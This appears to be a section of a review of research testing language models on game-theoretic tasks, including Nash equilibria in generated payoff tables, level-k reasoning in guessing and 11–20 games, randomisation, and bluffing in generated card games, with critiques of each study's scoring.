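A model can give the right answer for a well-known game without solving it. In Silva's *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, a small Mistral model correctly gave the equilibrium of matching pennies but chose heads in 78% of 1,000 trials, and in 82% when prompted to follow the equilibrium. It could still write a working program that tossed a fair coin.

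Silva then raised the opponent's prize for matching on heads from 1 to 7. This lowered the model's equilibrium probability of playing heads from 1/2 to 1/5, but the model wrote the same fair-coin program.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) made a similar change to the ultimatum game. One player proposes a split of 100 points, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. A refusal normally leaves both with nothing, but people often refuse offers of less than about a third of the points. In the altered version, a refusal gave the responder 40 points, so the best response was to refuse any offer below 40.

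Bin Tareaf gave twelve open-weight models the same offers, ranging from 10 to 50 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained specifically to reason, began accepting offers at the point where the payoffs favored it. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is closer to how people usually respond than to what the new payoffs reward. Recall doesn't explain every failure, since Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when refusing would have earned 40. Bin Tareaf had switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode, so they might do better with it on.

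### Tables generated afresh

A program can avoid the recall problem by drawing a new table for every question. Nie and colleagues did this with zero-sum games, filling each table with random whole numbers from −9 to 9 and rescaling them. Suppose the program draws these payoffs for Row, with Column receiving the same numbers with the sign reversed:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | −2 |
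| **Bottom** | −1 | 3 |

If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Row's average payoff is 5*p* − 1 when Column plays Left and 3 − 5*p* when Column plays Right. These are equal at *p* = 0.4, which is Row's equilibrium mix. By the same method, Column plays Left with probability 0.5 in equilibrium, and the value of the game is 1.

An answer of 50/50 for both players would pass here, because its normalised exploitability is about 0.04, below the pass mark of 0.10 described earlier. Row can get at most 1 against Column's mix, while Column can hold Row's mix to 0.5. The score is the gap of 0.5 divided by 12, which is twice the payoff range of 6. Naming Top and Left with certainty would score 0.5 and fail.

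Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, on 50 tables of each size. The best of four attempts counted.

| Player | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Base model with three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% | not tested |
| Every action equally likely | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| The single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
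| Trained on a solver's answers | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained on a solver's answers, first attempt only | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Trained to lower exploitability | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |
| Trained to lower exploitability, first attempt only | 77% | 50% | 21% | 7% |

With a success rate of 34%, the base model did much worse than a simple rule that never mixes. In a two-by-two table of four different random numbers, a cell is a pure equilibrium if it is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. This requires three of the numbers to fall in one particular order, which has a chance of 1 in 6. At most one of the four cells can qualify, so about two thirds of such tables have a pure equilibrium and don't require mixing. The base model must have missed many of these.

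Nie and colleagues report that the same model had perfect accuracy on named textbook games, and they conclude that it was recalling the answers. They don't break the results down by game. The classic games they mention, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, are not zero-sum, so the games being compared may differ in more than their names. Recall can't fully explain newer models' accuracy either. Most of the 144 tables in *TMGBench* have no famous name, and Qwen3-32B still solved nearly all of them, although finding a pure equilibrium only requires checking four cells.

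Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the success rate on two-by-two tables from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples led the model to copy a template. The scores are consistent with this explanation but aren't enough to confirm it.

#### Training on small tables

Nie and colleagues then trained the model in two ways, using only two-by-two and three-by-three tables. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the equilibrium computed by a solver. In the second, it trained without solutions, generating eight answers to each table and receiving higher rewards for those with lower exploitability.

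Both methods helped on larger tables that the model had never seen in training, but copying the solver worked better and more reliably. Three training runs with the exploitability reward scored 58%, 40% and 14% on five-by-five tables. On eight-by-eight tables with a different kind of payoff, normally distributed numbers, one run with that reward scored 83%, compared with 50% for the solver-trained model. When Nie and colleagues repeated the training, the exploitability reward averaged 36% and copying the solver averaged 49%.

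They also checked whether a trained model treated equivalent games alike. Shuffling the rows and columns changed its score by an average of 0.02 to 0.05, and shifting or rescaling the payoffs changed it by 0.03 to 0.04. A change of 0.05 is half the margin allowed for a pass. An exact solver's score would not change, so the model had learned an approximate method at best.

#### Table size and strategic difficulty

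Performance collapsed at around twelve actions per player, where the solver-trained model solved only 1% of ordinary twelve-by-twelve tables. A table that size has 144 numbers, so Nie and colleagues tested whether prompt length was the cause. They added irrelevant text to three-by-three games until the prompts were equally long, and success stayed at 83%, which suggests that length alone does not explain the failure.

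The better test enlarged the table without changing its equilibrium. It started with a three-by-three game and added rows in which every payoff to Row was lower than any in the original, so Row should never choose them. It also added columns that left Column worse off than any original column whenever Row kept to the original rows. The solver-trained model passed on 95% of these twelve-by-twelve tables and 97% of the twenty-by-twenty ones. When the same three-by-three block was surrounded by random numbers, which do change the equilibrium, the model passed on 6% of twelve-by-twelve tables. The base model failed on both kinds of table.

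Having to read and write a large table was therefore not enough to make the trained model fail. The result is weaker evidence that the model can eliminate bad actions in general, because the extreme numbers make the useless rows easy to spot. They also widen the payoff range. The researchers divide exploitability by this range, so the pass mark becomes more lenient for the original three-by-three game.

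Writing a valid answer was a separate difficulty. A version trained on tables with three to five actions did better on seven-by-seven tables, scoring 62%, but none of its answers for twelve-by-twelve tables had the required format. When the researchers trained the model to write out its working, 93% of its twelve-by-twelve answers were valid, but only 4% passed.

Formatting errors also spoiled the comparison with a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It scored almost perfectly on *TMGBench* but passed about 1% of Nie and colleagues' tables, because only 8% of its answers were in the right format. They don't treat this result as a test of its reasoning.

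The percentages are also rough, since 50 tables give a standard error of up to 7 points. They reflect the best of the model's four attempts, and in a real game nobody would pick the best one for it. Training adjusted less than 1% of the model's parameters, and although Llama-3-8B gave similar results with solver training, both models are small. The 2% score on five-by-five tables is weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

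### Deciding to randomise

To play a mixed strategy, a model has to decide to randomise and then produce a random choice. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested the first step by supplying the randomness needed for the second.

The game is based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji's horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and secretly picks one for each of seven rounds. The faster horse earns a point, a tie earns each side half a point, and no horse can race twice. In equilibrium, both players pick at random from the horses they have left. Against such an opponent, every pairing of horses is equally likely, so the order in which a player uses the horses doesn't affect the expected result. As in matching pennies, being predictable lowers a player's expected score only against an opponent who has noticed the pattern.

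Before each round, the software privately gave each model a randomly chosen horse that it could use or ignore. Yang assumed that a model trying to randomise would usually take the suggestion, while one following its own plan would match it only by chance. With seven horses left, the probability of a match is 0.66 if the model is randomising and 0.14 if it is following its own plan. A match therefore favours randomising by a factor of about 4.6, and a mismatch counts against it by a factor of 2.5. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these factors over a tournament.

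Yang had five models play each other and themselves, with ten tournaments per pairing. The weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the suggestions whatever the prompt said. Doubao kept playing its fastest horse early and did not adapt. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the suggestions more often when the prompt stated that random choice was the equilibrium, especially when playing each other. When the prompt told the Tian Ji story and encouraged clever tactics, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium but later rejected that guess in its own reasoning.

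If a model takes a suggestion after being told the answer, that is weak evidence that it understands why randomising helps. A low score also isn't always a mistake. The stronger models stopped randomising against the weaker ones and beat them by exploiting their habits, as a best response requires. A model that ignored the suggested horse but varied its choices unpredictably would also appear to be following a fixed plan.

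The newer models in Foster's uneven pennies game also differed in how often they used the random number generator. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in 85% of decisions when Row's prize was large. Their choice frequencies differed from equilibrium by an average of 2.2 and 4.8 percentage points, respectively, while exact equilibrium play would have differed by 1.9 through chance alone. An opponent could not reliably profit against either model. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the generator every time in the symmetric game but in only 38% of decisions when Row's prize was eight times the base prize. Nemotron 3.5 used it in 94% of decisions with large prizes but still played Column with the wrong frequencies, so its error was in choosing the probabilities.

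### What a payoff table can establish

A researcher can use new zero-sum tables and an exploitability score to establish that a model finds nearly unexploitable strategies for games it can't have memorised. But the prompt names the players, lists every action and gives a number for every outcome, so success does not show that the model could identify these in a messy situation, or that it would choose the same way when acting for someone. Failure on a table is also weak evidence about how a model would do in other games. Shadarevian and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra chose a zero-regret action 99% of the time in generated card games.

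Outside zero-sum games, what the researcher counts as success also matters. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated payoff tables with two to ten actions from seven families of games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. They told each model to maximise its own reward and informed it that the other player was running the same model. The two copies chose at the same time and could not communicate. The score is 0 when the players' total payoff equals that of the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 when the total is the highest possible, and −1 when it is the lowest possible.

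Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven families. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four families and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sinishaw and colleagues describe such results as beating Nash, but the phrase covers very different kinds of play. Two players who both hunt stag score 1 at a Nash equilibrium, while two who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma also score 1 but have an equilibrium accuracy of zero. With the payoffs used earlier for that game, a defector and a cooperator would earn a total of 5 and score (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 0.75, even though the cooperator would get nothing.

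Playing with a copy of itself helps a model when both players need to choose the same action. In games that reward choosing different actions, several of the open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome. Both copies had the same information and no way to decide which of them should take which action, so they tended to make the same choice.

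## Tests of best response to an opponent's expected play

A player who follows the equilibrium can lose to people who don't. In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, because if everyone picked the same higher number, any player could win alone by going slightly lower. But if the average is 36, the target is 24, and a player who picked 0 loses to anyone who picked a number from 1 to 47.

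Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, notes that human players' first-round guesses clustered near 37 in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, which would put the winning number near 25. To do well in such a group, a model must predict the others' guesses realistically.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning is a simple model of such expectations. A level-0 player ignores the other players' reasoning. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on:

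level-k action = best response to the level-(k − 1) action

In the guessing game, researchers usually assume that level-0 guesses average 50, the middle of the range. Ignoring the small effect of a player's own guess on the average, this gives

level-k guess = 50 × (2/3)^k

The guess is 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3, and it approaches 0 as the level rises. When the target is 24, the level 2 guess is closer than the guesses at levels 1 and 3, so deeper reasoning does not always produce a better guess.

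*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), a study of human players, gives examples of reasoning at each level. A level-1 player expects everyone to choose about 50 to 55 and suggests 35. A level-2 player thinks the others will expect 60 and therefore choose 40, so the player proposes two thirds of 40.

In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, players expect their opponents to be a mixture of all lower levels. A player who thinks that half of the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 41.7 and guesses 27.8.

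### The 11–20 game

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the 11–20 money request game in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

A level-0 player asks for 20, the largest safe amount. A level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on down to 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best response to it is 20, and the cycle starts again. The game therefore has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

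The mixed equilibrium follows from the payoffs. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays, on average, 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so the two requests pay the same when that chance is 5%. The same reasoning gives probabilities of 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. Asking for 14 would then pay only 19 on average.

People stop well short of a full cycle of best responses in Arad and Rubinstein's game. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates their average depth of reasoning at 1.78, between asking for 19 (depth 1) and asking for 18 (depth 2).

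### Separating belief from choice

In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) divide strategic thinking into a belief about the opponent, an evaluation of each action's payoff given that belief, and a choice. In some tests they told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned, so a wrong answer had to come from the evaluation or the choice. In others they did not give the model this information, and inferred its belief from its choices and written reasoning.

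They tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode. The models played the guessing game, the 11–20 game and a new game with no story, in which both players receive the number in the chosen cell:

| | K | L | M | N | O | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 75 | 27 | 96 | 39 | 8 | 18 |
| **B** | 77 | 56 | 22 | 18 | 84 | 30 |
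| **C** | 72 | 63 | 41 | 81 | 48 | 77 |
| **D** | 73 | 37 | 26 | 82 | 24 | 92 |
| **E** | 45 | 26 | 91 | 19 | 85 | 32 |
| **F** | 58 | 48 | 83 | 67 | 25 | 94 |

If Row expects Column to play K, Row's best response is B, with a payoff of 77. Column's best response to B is O, with a payoff of 84. The chain continues through E and M to A, where it stops because A and M are best responses to each other and so form a pure equilibrium. A chain starting from L runs through C, N, D and P to F and ends at the other pure equilibrium, F with P. A model can't reproduce these chains from the literature on famous games.

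The score was regret against the stated belief. In the 11–20 game and the table game, an answer counted as correct only if its regret was zero. In the guessing game, it had to be within 5% of the number for the correct level.

#### When researchers set the depth

Most of the models could best-respond to opponents at fairly deep levels, and reasoning models did so more reliably than the others. The guessing game caused the most errors. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli made it less familiar by using eleven players, a range of 1,250 to 8,761 and a multiplier of 0.9, so each level required an awkward multiplication. They attribute most of the errors to arithmetic, partly because many answers counted as correct when they widened the tolerance to 10%. This evidence is weakened by the choice of multiplier, since 0.9 puts neighbouring levels about 10% apart and the wider tolerance can therefore also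 accept an answer one level too deep.

#### When models choose the depth

The researchers then let the models play people in the same game without specifying how deeply the people would reason. Six of the eight models most often chose level 3 or 4, although they could go deeper. (o3-mini usually went to level 9, and a small Mistral model usually stopped at level 1.)

Some models reasoned to a deeper level, then chose the answer from a shallower one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did this in 37% of runs and o3 in 21%. In one run, Claude worked out the level-4 answer, 3,285, but chose 3,650 because it expected most players to stop between levels 1 and 3. That was a good choice given its belief, since an equal mix of those three levels would average about 4,070, making the target about 3,660.

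In another experiment, the researchers used the standard guessing game and changed only the description of the opponents. The table gives each model's most common level.

| Model | People | Language models | Experts | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
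| o3-mini | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | 4 | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | Equilibrium | 5 | Equilibrium |

Against people, five models usually played level 2, guessing about 22, which is close to the winning number that Nagel's results imply. DeepSeek V3 played level 4, guessing about 10, and would probably have lost. All eight models would have been wrong against people if scored on equilibrium accuracy.

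Human players make a similar adjustment. In a laboratory experiment with cash prizes, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people guessed lower numbers against language models than against other people and chose 0 more often.

Other tests suggest that models overestimate people. Teo reports that models in *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) guessed around 18, well below the human figure of 37. A wrong belief about people could explain those guesses, but not another result from the same study. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 50, the target is 23.3, which is closer to 20. Choosing 0 is therefore safe whatever the opponent does, yet the models failed to take advantage of this.

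#### Failure to randomise

In the 11–20 game, several models chose numbers in the equilibrium range of 15 to 20, particularly against an expert. But they usually settled on one or a few numbers instead of spreading their choices as the equilibrium requires. DeepSeek R1 came closest to equilibrium, yet half of its choices would have had to change to match the equilibrium probabilities, compared with 96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference.

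In one reply, o3-mini correctly stated that every number from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average against an equilibrium opponent, then chose 15 as the natural focal point. Always choosing 15, like always showing heads in matching pennies, doesn't lower its expected payoff until an opponent learns of the habit. That opponent could then ask for 14 and collect 34, leaving o3-mini with 15.

The best choice against people depends on how often they ask for each number, so predicting their average request accurately isn't enough. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models tend to underestimate how much people's responses vary. That error would matter less in the guessing game, where only the average determines the target.

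### Opponents described in words and opponents seen in action

A model often has to infer an opponent's reasoning from the opponent's past actions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) compares this task with the easier one in which the prompt describes the opponent's reasoning.

They first had to fix a problem with existing games, where players at different levels of reasoning can choose the same action. Suppose two players are dividing a pile of items, and a level-0 player claims some of them. A level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player responds by claiming the same items as the level-0 player, so an observer can't tell level 0 from level 2.

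Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which players at levels 0 to 9 all choose different actions. The first is the 11–20 game with its numbers and bonuses changed, so that players at successive levels choose 70, 68, 66 and so on. In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize of 12, and players at each level bid one more than those at the level below. In the Nash demand game, two players claim shares of 20, and players at higher levels generally claim slightly less. The fourth game puts five players in a ring, where each responds to both neighbours. The correct choices for levels 0 to 5 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 gets level 4 wrong.

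In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's reasoning. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions, which contained some random variation. The table shows how often each model chose the action one level above its opponent's, first with the description and then with the least noisy histories.

| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
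|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% / 81% | 54% / 14% | 49% / 2% | 41% / 61% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91% / 91% | 93% / 10% | 84% / 1% | 86% / 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% / 90% | 88% / 14% | 88% / 3% | 71% / 66% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90% / 81% | 91% / 18% | 87% / 1% | 87% / 55% |

When given a description, every model except Sonnet usually answered correctly, even against opponents who reason many levels deep. Qwen and DeepSeek also did so in the ring game, so they weren't just extending a simple pattern.

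Sonnet usually fell one level short when the target level was above 4. Its individual steps were correct, but it took too few of them. The prompt's wording also changes above level 4, from a description such as "a deeply strategic thinker" to a numbered level, and Sonnet may have mistaken the opponent's level for its own. Zhang and Sarkar caution that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of greater depth.

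#### When the scored answer is not the best response

Accuracy fell sharply in two of the games when the models had to rely on past actions. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as a weakness in learning from an opponent's play, but the scoring could also explain the drop. They counted an answer as correct if it was the best response to the opponent's most likely action. A different answer can have a higher expected payoff when the opponent's other possible actions are taken into account.

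For example, a level-6 opponent in the auction is most likely to bid 6, and the answer scored as correct is 7. Under the study's sampling rule, a version of the logit rule described earlier, the opponent bids 6 about 63% of the time, 7 about 23% and 8 about 9%. Against this mix, a bid of 7 earns 2.1 on average and a bid of 8 earns 3.0.

Repeating the calculation for all ten opponents shows that a perfect best-responder would match the answer scored as correct against only one opponent, but come within one level of it against nine. Its accuracy would therefore be 10%, or 90% counting near misses. The models scored 10 to 18%, or 78 to 90% counting near misses.

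The gap is wider in the Nash demand game. A level-1 opponent most often demands 19, so the scored answer is 18. That demand earns about 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns about 10.5.

In the modified 11–20 game, large bonuses keep the opponent's choices concentrated on one number, so the scored answer is usually the true best response. The models did well in this game. Against the deepest-reasoning opponent, they chose 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to level 0. But choosing 70 guaranteed 70, more than the roughly 68 that 50 would have earned on average.

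The low scores are thus poor evidence that the models responded badly to what they saw. Regret against the opponent's full range of actions would be a fairer measure.

#### Updating during play

In a repeated game, a best-responder also has to revise its expectations. Teo tested this with Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models, in a game where four players each decide how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 on each one. People typically start by contributing about half and then give less over the rounds. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and didn't stop when the prompt announced the last round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for a type of game and do not update it.

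### Fitting a depth to a model's choices

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the depth of reasoning of 22 models from their choices in 13 games. Its statistical model treats each choice as coming from a player whose level varies randomly around an average, τ (tau). Higher-level players respond more sharply to payoffs, and how much more sharply depends on a precision parameter, γ (gamma). The researchers collected 30 replies per game and found the τ and γ that best fit the choices.

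The results varied greatly between games. OpenAI's o1 had the highest depth in the basic competitive game, 4.74, but only 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive game, a type that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Jia and colleagues found that in its written reasoning, o1 consistently looked for the action with the best worst-case outcome, sometimes assuming that its opponent wanted to hurt it. This may explain part of the difference, since that approach suits a zero-sum game but is too cautious when players need to trust each other. Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects in the competitive game, raising Claude 3 Opus's depth from 1.13 to 4.26 and lowering GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51.

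A low τ need not mean shallow reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every level above 0 prefers to defect, so the choices can't distinguish level 1 from level 5. If γ is high, the formula attributes almost all cooperation to level-0 players, who choose at random:

predicted cooperation rate ≈ e^(−τ) ÷ 2

A τ of 0.14 corresponds to cooperating about 43% of the time, while o3-mini's 3.35 corresponds to less than 2%, so "depth" in this game mostly measures how often a model defects.

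A high τ can also be meaningless. When γ is zero, the fitted model predicts random choices at every depth, so the data can't determine τ. In one game with uncertain payoffs, Claude 3 Opus and o1 both have a τ of 4.225, among the highest in the study, but their γ rounds to zero.

Six models scored higher than human participants in a game from earlier research on people. Jia and colleagues warn that a higher score is not necessarily better, because an application may need a model that reasons as people do.

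Jia and colleagues also assigned the models demographic identities and measured the change in reasoning depth (τ). For example, a female identity raised GPT-4o's depth by about 0.27, and a homosexual identity raised DeepSeek R1's by 0.30. They see such shifts as evidence of bias. However, their main tables mark only 30 of 484 estimated effects as significant at the 5% level, and about 24 would be expected to reach significance by chance if identities had no effect. Some of the effects may be real, but they need a repeat test.

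### Does written reasoning explain the choice?

Much of the evidence about models' beliefs comes from the reasoning they write before answering. The main objection is that this reasoning may not describe what produced the choice. A model could choose a number first and then write a plausible justification.

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli acknowledge that their method depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the models made their choices. They defend it by noting that asking for written reasoning had only a mild, though consistent, effect on the depth of those choices. This suggests that the request didn't distort the results much, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, because a justification written after the fact would also leave the choice unchanged.

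In their data from the 11–20 game, DeepSeek V3 used the word "Nash" in 466 of 500 replies, but in 363 of those it chose a number outside the equilibrium range. DeepSeek R1 used the word in 345 replies and chose outside the range in only 13.

Zhang and Sarkar checked the connection more directly by having another model extract the opponent's expected action from each piece of reasoning, without seeing the action the player submitted. When the prompt described the opponent, the expected and submitted actions nearly always implied the same depth. They regard this agreement as an upper estimate because they had to leave out replies whose depth they couldn't determine. Smaller models may be less consistent. A guessing-game study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that mismatches between their stated beliefs and intentions led to poor guesses.

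Even if a model's choices always matched its stated beliefs, that wouldn't prove that the beliefs caused the choices. A better test is to change the belief and see whether the choice changes accordingly. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli did this by specifying in the prompt how deeply the opponent reasoned, and most models adjusted their answers correctly. Researchers can also see that the models guess differently against people, experts and copies of themselves without reading their reasoning. To test the written reasoning itself, researchers could edit the expected opponent action partway through a reply and let the model continue from there.

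## Card games scored against computed equilibria

A payoff table shows both players the whole game before they choose. In a card game, each player holds cards the other cannot see, so bluffing is part of sound play.

### Why sound play includes bluffing

Suppose two players each put one chip in the pot and play with a jack, a queen and a king. Column holds the queen and both players know it. Row is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, and only Row knows which. Row can check, which ends the hand, or bet one more chip. If Row bets, Column can match the chip (call) or give up the pot (fold). Unless Column folds, the higher card wins.

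Row should always bet the king. If Row never bets the jack, Column can fold whenever Row bets, and Row averages zero. Row does better by sometimes bluffing with the jack. Compared with folding, a call costs Column 1 chip against the king and gains 3 against the jack, so Column is indifferent when Row bets one jack for every three kings, which means bluffing with a third of the jacks. Compared with not betting, a bluff gains Row 2 chips if Column folds and loses 1 if Column calls, so Row is indifferent when Column calls two thirds of the time. With these strategies, Row averages a third of a chip per deal.

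Hidden cards also make the equilibrium harder to compute. In chess, a program can look for the best move from the current position alone. Here, Column's best reply to a bet depends on how often Row would have bet with a jack, even in deals where Row has the king. A solver therefore has to work out, at the same time, the strategies for every hand a player might hold. This is easy with three cards, but *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the game tree of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at more than 10^164 nodes. Libratus, the program that beat four professionals at this game, needed over 15 million core-hours.

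### Betting games made by a program

For GENSTRAT, Shadarevian and colleagues wrote a program that generates small card games that last a few moves. It samples a deck, a number of private cards and a sequence of phases, which can include betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to peek at a card or swap one. It then assembles a rulebook from each component's text. The researchers kept 2,000 of 12,351 games, rejecting those that ran too long, favoured one seat or contained rules that hardly ever applied. From the 2,000, they picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

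In one of the harder games, each player antes 3 of 10 chips and gets three cards from a deck of eight, the ten through king in two suits. Between betting rounds, a player can peek at one of the opponent's cards, which costs a chip half the time. The highest total wins, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king counts for 3 fewer, so a king is worth no more than a ten. A model can't have memorised the solution to a game like this. General knowledge of poker can still help, and the researchers count that as part of the skill they want to measure.

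#### The tournament

Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. Each pair of models played a deal twice under the same conditions, swapping seats. The models read the rulebook, saw only what a player in their seat could see, and had no memory of earlier deals or information about who they were playing.

The researchers estimated each model's strength from its chip margins, setting the average model at zero. GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72 chips a game, followed by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at about +0.63. Their margins of error overlap, so first place is uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56, far behind the next weakest, Qwen 3.5, at −0.55.

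The gap between the top and bottom models was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest. That is a 70% increase, or 35% after adjusting for the higher stakes in the hardest games. The difficulty score also favoured features that separated the models, which makes a wider gap on "hard" games less surprising. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using temporal contingency, a feature they had measured without any model results, and found a gap of 5.2 chips. Temporal contingency measures how much the comparison between actions changes with later play and unseen cards. A single guess about a hidden coin would get the maximum score even though it involves no planning ahead, so the wider gap may reflect difficulty with hidden information as well as with planning.

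A tournament rating also depends on who else is playing. One of the 50 games resembles the three-card example above, with a publicly known queen. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived its equilibrium in their written reasoning, including the rule that a player with the jack should bluff 9 times in 13. But hardly anyone in the tournament bluffed, so GPT-5.4 did well by folding its queens. Astra bluffed against Llama, which called every time, and lost six chips on each bluff. Astra's strength in that game was −0.95. Bluffing was sound equilibrium play but a bad response to Llama, and Astra could not learn that from a single deal.

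### Play against exact solutions

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of these 50 games, 26 exactly and one almost exactly. Ten models played both seats against the solutions, and none beat the equilibrium. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal.

There were 1,080 matches in all, but each model played only four deals of each game. The 95% interval for the frontier group runs from a loss of 0.24 chips a deal to a gain of 0.28, so a modest loss is still possible.

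Better evidence comes from 66,306 decisions that the models made in 24 of the solved games during the tournament. The researchers computed the regret of each action, assuming that both players followed the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra chose zero-regret actions 99.1% of the time overall and at least 98.6% of the time at every level of difficulty. For the frontier models as a group, the share of zero-regret actions fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third, and for the weakest models it fell from 89% to 69%.

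Even the weakest models score fairly high because a decision often has several optimal actions. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose differently in a solved game, both choices were optimal 83% of the time. The solved games are also the smaller ones. Only two games from the hardest third of the benchmark could be scored this way, so Astra's near-perfect record covers few of the hardest games.

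#### A limited test of exploitability

A model can have zero regret and still choose actions at the wrong frequencies. To check for this, the researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium mixes between actions. The strongest models nearly always chose the equilibrium's more common action. GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of these points.

The researchers conclude that no model mixes actions as the equilibrium does, which is slightly too strong for GPT-5.4. After allowing for chance, GPT-5.4 put about 7% of its probability on the wrong action, and the margin of error includes zero. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest value errors but put 19% on the wrong action, more than the older GPT-5.4. The test provides little information about mixing for three of Google's models, because the researchers called them with a fixed random seed, which made the ten answers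 repeat.

These habits account for the exploitability estimates given earlier, which were about 0.06 chips a deal on average for the top models and 0.13 for the weakest. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about 0.02.

The estimates assume equilibrium play everywhere else, which can make them much too low. The weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal to the equilibrium strategy, so a best response must win at least that much from them, about seven times the estimate of 0.13. This probably matters less for GPT-6 Astra, which makes few value errors, but several small habits could still add up to more than 0.02.

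### Opponents with written strategies

An equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. To test whether models could exploit them, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategies, as programs, for both seats of 20 games. Other models then played against these programs. In some matches, the prompt included the opposing program and a description of it in words. In others, played on the same deals, it included neither.

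Seeing the strategy was worth about 0.72 chips a game. For five games, the researchers could also compute the best and worst possible responses to each program and score the models from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | not tested |
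| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

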